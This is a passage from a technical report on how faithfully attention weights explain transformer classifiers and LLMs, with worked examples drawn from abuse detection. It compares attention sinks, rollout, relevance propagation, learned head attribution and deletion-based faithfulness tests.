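where xⱼ is the vector of token j, αᵢⱼ is the attention that token i pays to it, and f is a transformation that the head learns. If f(xⱼ) is a very short vector, a large weight on it adds little. In the invented example below, the input includes a separator, a special token that BERT places at the end of each text. Suppose that all three transformed vectors point in the same direction.

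| Token | Attention weight | Length of f(x) | Weight × length | Share of the output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| stupid | 0.20 | 8 | 1.60 | 55% |
| clown | 0.10 | 6 | 0.60 | 21% |
| Separator | 0.70 | 1 | 0.70 | 24% |

A heat map of the weights would show a head that mostly ignores the insult, although the insult supplies three-quarters of its output.

Differences this large do occur in BERT. Kobayashi and colleagues ran it on 992 passages from Wikipedia and found that vector lengths ranged from 0.96 to 12.66 in the most variable head. Lengths varied less in a typical head, where the standard deviation was 22% of the mean. Short vectors offset large weights most strongly for the separator, whose weight and length had a rank correlation of −0.69. For ordinary words the correlation was only −0.06, so weights mislead most about separators and punctuation. BERT also gave common words shorter vectors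 than rare ones, while its weights hardly depended on how common a word was. A map of weights alone may therefore overstate the influence of words like "the" relative to a slur.

Attention in translation can be checked against human judgement, because people can mark which German word corresponds to which English one. In the best layer of a transformer, Kobayashi and colleagues found an alignment error of 29.8% with weights alone and 25.0% with weight times length, compared with 28.4% for fast-align, the statistical program mentioned earlier. Both attention figures come from matching the weights to the word the decoder had just received. When they matched the weights to the word it was about to produce, the errors rose to 47.7% and 41.4%. The weights that agreed best with the human alignments were therefore one position away from where a reader would look for them, much as in Koehn and Knowles's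 German–English system.

A vector's length is still an imperfect measure of its importance, because a long vector may point in a direction that doesn't affect the final layer's output, and the calculation covers one layer at a time.

### Attention sinks

In large language models, the first token often receives most of the attention, regardless of its meaning. Researchers call this token an attention sink, and it is usually a special marker that starts every input. In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) ran 170 prompts through three sizes of Llama 3.1 and counted the attention heads that gave the first token more than 80% of their attention on average.

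| Model | Heads | Heads with a strong sink |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1,024 | 46% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 5,120 | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 16,128 | 78% |

Attention sinks also occur in long inputs. *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (2023) reports that in texts of 4,096 tokens, more than half of the last token's attention often went to the first token in every layer except the bottom two.

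The sink seems to let a head do nothing. Softmax forces the weights to sum to 1, so a head must assign all its attention even when no token is relevant. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) found that the first token's value vector is much shorter than those of other tokens, so attending to it adds very little to the head's output. Barbero and colleagues describe a head in the language model Gemma 7B that attends sharply to an apostrophe when one has just occurred and otherwise to the start marker. In their example, the apostrophe has the longest value vector and the start marker has the shortest.

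Barbero and colleagues argue that models need this because too much mixing would make all the tokens' vectors alike. When they changed one word in a prompt, such as "greatest" to "best", the change spread much further through Gemma without the start marker. But removing the marker also raised the loss from 2.69 to 7.56 in one of their small models, which they had trained with the marker always in first place. Some of the extra disturbance in Gemma may therefore come from an input unlike its training data. Their training experiments provide better evidence, since sinks hardly formed in small models trained on stretches of 128 tokens but became common in those trained on longer stretches.

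Sinks can make heat maps of abusive posts misleading. Barbero and colleagues found that a model trained without a start marker uses the first token of the text as its sink instead. If the whole input is a post that begins with "Liberals", a heavy weight on that word could look like a correct identification of the target when the word is only getting attention because it comes first.

The other problem is that the obvious repair, dropping the first token and rescaling the remaining weights, can make an idle head appear to have found an insult. If the head gives 0.97 to the start marker, 0.02 to "stupid" and 0.01 to "clown", rescaling raises the weight on "stupid" to 0.67. The sink may also contain information. *BOS Summary* (2026) cites an analysis arguing that sinks in models that process images and text encode global information that affects the output.

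### What a weight omits in a one-layer classifier

A heat map of attention also can't show whether a word counted for or against a label, because attention weights are never negative. Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024), in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, derive what gradients and LIME measure instead, for a transformer classifier with a single layer. With one head, the classifier's score is f = Σₜ αₜ (θ · vₜ), where vₜ is the value vector of token t and θ is the vector of the final layer. The gradient for token t is then

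αₜ [Wᵥᵀθ + ((θ · vₜ − f) / √d) Wₖᵀq]

Wᵥ and Wₖ are the matrices that produce the values and keys, q is the CLS token's query, and d is the dimension of the keys. The first term in the brackets is the effect of changing what the token contributes. The second is the effect of changing how much attention it gets, which matters only if its evidence, θ · vₜ, differs from the weighted average f. Since αₜ multiplies both terms, tokens with high attention weights tend to have large gradients, as in Jain and Wallace's networks with the "average" encoder.

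For long texts, LIME's score for a word that occurs once is approximately

1.5 × (αₜ θ · vₜ − α′ₜ θ · v′ₜ)

where α′ₜ and v′ₜ belong to the placeholder that LIME puts in the deleted word's position. Suppose that a joking post contains "love", with a weight of 0.4 and evidence of −2, and "idiot", with a weight of 0.3 and evidence of 3, and that the placeholder carries no evidence. LIME would give "love" −1.2 and "idiot" 1.35. Attention would rank "love" first, and a moderator might conclude that the classifier considered it abusive.

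Lopardo and colleagues show something similar in a trained sentiment classifier. All the methods they compared gave a high score to "questionable", but only LIME and gradient times input marked it as negative. Attention ranked "popular" highest.

Lopardo and colleagues conclude that gradients and LIME give more useful insights than attention weights. Their formulas prove that both methods account for the final layer, which attention weights ignore, but can't show how well either method works in a deep transformer. The researchers acknowledge that errors may accumulate over many layers. LIME's score also depends on the choice of placeholder.

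### Following attention through the layers

Abnar and Zuidema try to recover one weight per input word by tracing attention back through all the layers. They average the heads in each layer and allow for the residual connection by mixing the weights equally with an identity matrix, in which each token attends only to itself:

A = 0.5 × attention + 0.5 × identity

Their first method, attention rollout, multiplies these matrices from the top layer to the bottom.

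In a hypothetical two-layer transformer, the CLS token gives 0.9 of its upper-layer attention to "clown" and 0.1 to "stupid". In the lower layer, "clown" gives 0.8 to "stupid" and 0.2 to itself, while the other tokens attend only to themselves. The raw upper-layer weights make "clown" nine times as important as "stupid". Adjusting for residual connections changes these weights to 0.45 and 0.05, with 0.5 remaining at CLS, and changes the lower-layer weights for "clown" to 0.4 on "stupid" and 0.6 on itself. Rollout therefore gives "stupid" 0.05 + 0.45 × 0.4 = 0.23 and "clown" 0.45 × 0.6 = 0.27. By this measure, the two words are almost equally important, because much of the information CLS received from "clown" had come from "stupid".

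Attention flow, the second method, treats the weights as the capacities of pipes and computes how much could flow from each word to the CLS token. A path carries only as much as its narrowest pipe. In this example, 0.05 can flow from "stupid" directly and 0.40 through "clown", for a total of 0.45. The same amount can flow from "clown", so the method ranks the two words equally.

Abnar and Zuidema tested both methods on a transformer that predicts whether a sentence's next verb is singular or plural. They compared each method with gradients and with blank-out scores, which measure the change in the output when a placeholder replaces a word. They also tested a sentiment classifier based on DistilBERT. The table shows mean rank correlations.

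| Weights | Verb task, blank-out | Verb task, gradients | Sentiment, gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention, first layer | 0.69 | 0.53 | 0.12 |
| Raw attention, last layer | 0.29 | 0.46 | 0.09 |
| Rollout, last layer | 0.71 | 0.54 | 0.13 |
| Flow, last layer | 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.14 |

On the verb task, both methods did much better than raw attention in the last layer, but rollout was barely better in the first layer, where the tokens have not yet mixed. On sentiment, the task most like abuse detection, every correlation was close to zero. Neely and colleagues found that agreement with gradients is a weak standard, but developers still have little reason from these figures to trust rollout on abusive posts.

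Attention rollout leaves out the lengths of the value vectors and the layers between the attention layers. It also produces the same map for every label. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) therefore treats rollout results as a description of attention, not of how the hidden states evolve.

Abnar and Zuidema warn that early tokens get extra weight in a decoder because more tokens can attend to them, and sinks must make this worse. *AtMan* (2023), which explains models by suppressing attention to parts of the input, adapted rollout to a decoder and compared it with suppression on finding the text relevant to a question. Rollout had a mean average precision of 23.1 and a recall of 53.4, compared with 73.7 and 93.4 for suppression. The paper rejected attention flow as too slow for large models. The computation it needs grows with the fourth power of the number of tokens,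 so a text ten times as long takes about 10,000 times as much.

### Relevance propagation

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) lists rollout and layer-wise relevance propagation as standard methods for transformers. Relevance propagation divides the output score among the tokens, working back layer by layer to the input. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) describes the method's main rule, conservation, which requires the contributions in each layer to add up to the output score.

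In the worked example at the start of this report, the score of 2.11 for "you stupid clown" was the sum of 0.045 for "you", 1.33 for "stupid" and 0.735 for "clown". Suppose 60% of the evidence in the hidden state at "clown" came from "stupid" in the layer below. Relevance propagation would move 0.441 from "clown" to "stupid", giving 0.045, 1.771 and 0.294. The total is still 2.11, but the contribution of "stupid" now includes the evidence that had moved to "clown". Unlike rollout, relevance propagation starts from a particular label's score and can assign negative contributions.

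Earlier versions of layer-wise relevance propagation for transformers left out some of the layers between the attention layers. Achtibat et al. (2024), in *AttnLRP*, extended the method to attention layers and tested it on the language models Llama 2, Mixtral 8x7B and Flan-T5, as well as on image models. They report more faithful results than alternative methods, with about as much computation as one backward pass through the network, which is far less than LIME needs.

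Conservation doesn't guarantee a correct explanation, since a rule can preserve the total while crediting the wrong word. *Revisiting LRP* also finds that existing versions of LRP for transformers break conservation because they don't account for how the model encodes word positions. This could matter for targeted abuse, where word order can determine who insults whom.

### Learning which heads to use

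Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, keep the raw weights but learn how far to trust each head. They measure the influence of a piece of text by how much its removal lowers the probability of the model's response. Their score for a piece of text s is

score(s) = Σₕ cₕ × (attention that head h pays to s)

where cₕ is a learned coefficient and the sum covers every head in every layer. Llama 3.1 8B therefore needs 1,024 coefficients.

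To learn the coefficients, they removed a random half of the text from each of 2,000 examples, 32 times per example. They adjusted the coefficients until the scores predicted the effects as well as possible. This takes about as much compute as running the model 64,000 times, but it happens only once. After that, scoring a new response takes less than half the time of one run of the model.

The learned scores consistently beat gradients and a plain average of the heads on Llama 3.1 8B, Phi-3.5-mini and a reasoning model based on DeepSeek-R1. They did about as well as a LIME-style linear model, which was fitted separately to each response and needed at least 32 runs each time. The plain average was especially poor for Phi-3.5-mini. In one example, the model had to find a kicker's shortest field goal in an American football report. A head in layer 19 attended to the distances of his three field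 goals, while the average gave its highest score to a seemingly arbitrary token.

This is the strongest evidence that attention weights in large language models contain faithful information. It also explains how a developer could still get a bad heat map from those weights, because averaging counts useless heads as much as useful ones. Coefficients from a general set of instructions worked about as well as coefficients from the task itself, so a developer might not need labelled examples of abuse to apply the method.

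The test favours the method, since Cohen-Wang and colleagues train it to predict the effects of removing text and then judge it by those effects. They remove text by preventing every attention head from attending to it, which avoids broken sentences but still gives the model an unusual input. *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026) trains a similar method for models that reason about images, using only examples that the model answered correctly. That would be a poor choice of training data for moderation, because people most need explanations of wrong decisions.

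### Fairer deletion tests for decoders

Comparisons between explanation methods are only as good as the deletion tests behind them. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found a serious flaw in one recent kind, which keeps each word with a probability equal to its importance score. A method that gives high scores to everything keeps more words, and so it seems to have found the important ones. On film reviews, random scores kept 80 words on average and attention kept 17. The random scores got 0.132 for sufficiency, against 0.052 for attention. (In this test, higher is better for both sufficiency and comprehensiveness.)

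Their correction raises all of a method's scores to the same power, which they choose so that every method keeps the same expected share of words. For example, if two words have scores of 0.25 and 0.81, the expected share is 53%. Taking the square roots of the scores, 0.5 and 0.9, raises it to 70%. Huang and Chan repeat the test for shares from 5% to 95% and combine the results.

They applied it to Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, using two sets of film reviews, a set of yes-or-no questions and two text-generation tasks. Raw attention from the last layer now did better than random scores at finding words to keep. Its average sufficiency was 0.493 in one model and 0.461 in the other, compared with 0.427 and 0.365 for random scores. No method was clearly best, and attention came close to the gradient methods in both models.

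Attention did worse at finding words whose removal changes the output. On single sentences from film reviews, the closest match to tweets in length, its comprehensiveness was 0.296 and 0.336, compared with 0.312 and 0.466 for random scores. Nearly every other method also did worse than random scores on these sentences. The test may be partly responsible, because removing random words from a short sentence can destroy its meaning as thoroughly as removing the important ones.

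Huang and Chan's method, Grad-ELLM, multiplies a token's attention by its value vector and by the gradient, much like the product that worked best for Serrano and Smith. It had the highest average comprehensiveness in both models. In one model, however, the scores for the yes-or-no questions were several times larger than the rest and dominated the average. On the other four datasets, raw attention averaged 0.567 and Grad-ELLM 0.550. The results therefore support checking attention against random scores on the task at hand, but they don't establish a general replacement for attention.

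### Changing where a model attends

A more direct way to test whether attention matters is to change it and observe the effect. In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, Dangal and Shakya changed the attention given to articles, prepositions and punctuation, which some researchers think help a model carry information across a sentence. They added a fixed bias to these tokens' attention scores before the softmax in every head and layer.

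A bias of 2 raised attention to the biased tokens by 16% in OPT-1.3B and by 24% in LLaMA-3.2-1B, measured at a distance of five tokens. The overall shift was modest, given that the same bias in a single head multiplies a token's weight relative to unbiased tokens by 7.4.

The models gained roughly nothing from it. GPT-2 and LLaMA-3.2-1B showed no significant improvement at any distance. OPT-1.3B improved by up to 2.8 percentage points at short distances and got worse by up to 1.5 at longer ones, for a net effect of about zero. LLaMA-3.2-3B got worse by up to 5 points, but this result comes from only two runs. The paper gives a formula for such losses over distance, but only for attention itself, so it is hard to tell what these points mean for the model's predictions.

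Dangal and Shakya conclude that these tokens help through the information in their hidden states, not the attention they receive. In a separate experiment, inserting commas between clauses harmed predictions less than inserting random words, which fits this view. But the commas and random words went into different places, so position may explain part of the difference.

Dangal and Shakya also argue that a model's loss of attention over distance doesn't predict how well it retrieves facts. In a test of recalling one name among four, OPT-1.3B succeeded 84.0% of the time at a distance of 80 tokens and LLaMA-3.2-1B 58.5%. They say this is the opposite of what attention would predict. But by their own figures, OPT's attention fell by 82% over that distance and LLaMA's by 90%, so the model that kept more of its attention also recalled the name more often.

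Their experiment provides little evidence about abuse classifiers. It used base models of up to 3.2 billion parameters and included no classification task. It also applied the same bias to every head, although Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that heads differ greatly in usefulness. The experiment checked the shift in attention only at a distance of five tokens, so the bias may have had a weaker effect at the longer distances. More attention to "of" and "the" is also unlikely to help a classifier find an insult. A more relevant test would be to raise the attention on words that annotators had marked, without retraining the model.

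### Explaining a language model's moderation decisions

A moderator can ask a language model to judge a post and give a written reason, which no recurrent classifier could supply. The reason may be plausible without being faithful to how the model reached its decision. If the model writes that a tweet insults liberals as a group, the word "liberals" may not have influenced the label. Cohen-Wang and colleagues mention checking such explanations as one use for methods like theirs. They also distinguish text that influenced a response from text that merely supports it. A model might correctly quote the rule that a post breaks even though it based its decision on one slur.

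Checking which words influenced a decision is harder when the model reasons before it answers. Suppose that a model's reasoning repeats the word "stupid" from the post and the model then answers "abusive". Hiding "stupid" in the post but not in the reasoning may barely change the answer. A developer would have to let the model reason again without the word, or trace the influence in two steps, from the answer to the reasoning and then from the reasoning to the post.

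It is uncertain how well attention would explain a large language model's decisions about abuse. The experiments by Abnar and Zuidema, Cohen-Wang and colleagues, and Huang and Chan used reviews, news, questions and other general text, not posts labelled for abuse. BERT's attention did about as well as LIME on HateXplain, but BERT is a small encoder trained for that task. A similar test of a decoder could put HateXplain posts in a prompt and score only the words of the post, since the instructions and the start marker would otherwise receive much of the attention. The test should compare raw attention, a learned combination of heads, LIME and random scores, removing the same number of words for each.

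Such a comparison requires access to the model's internal workings, so it is limited to open models, as Huang and Chan note of their own method. A platform that uses a closed model can still delete a word from the post and check whether the model's answer changes.
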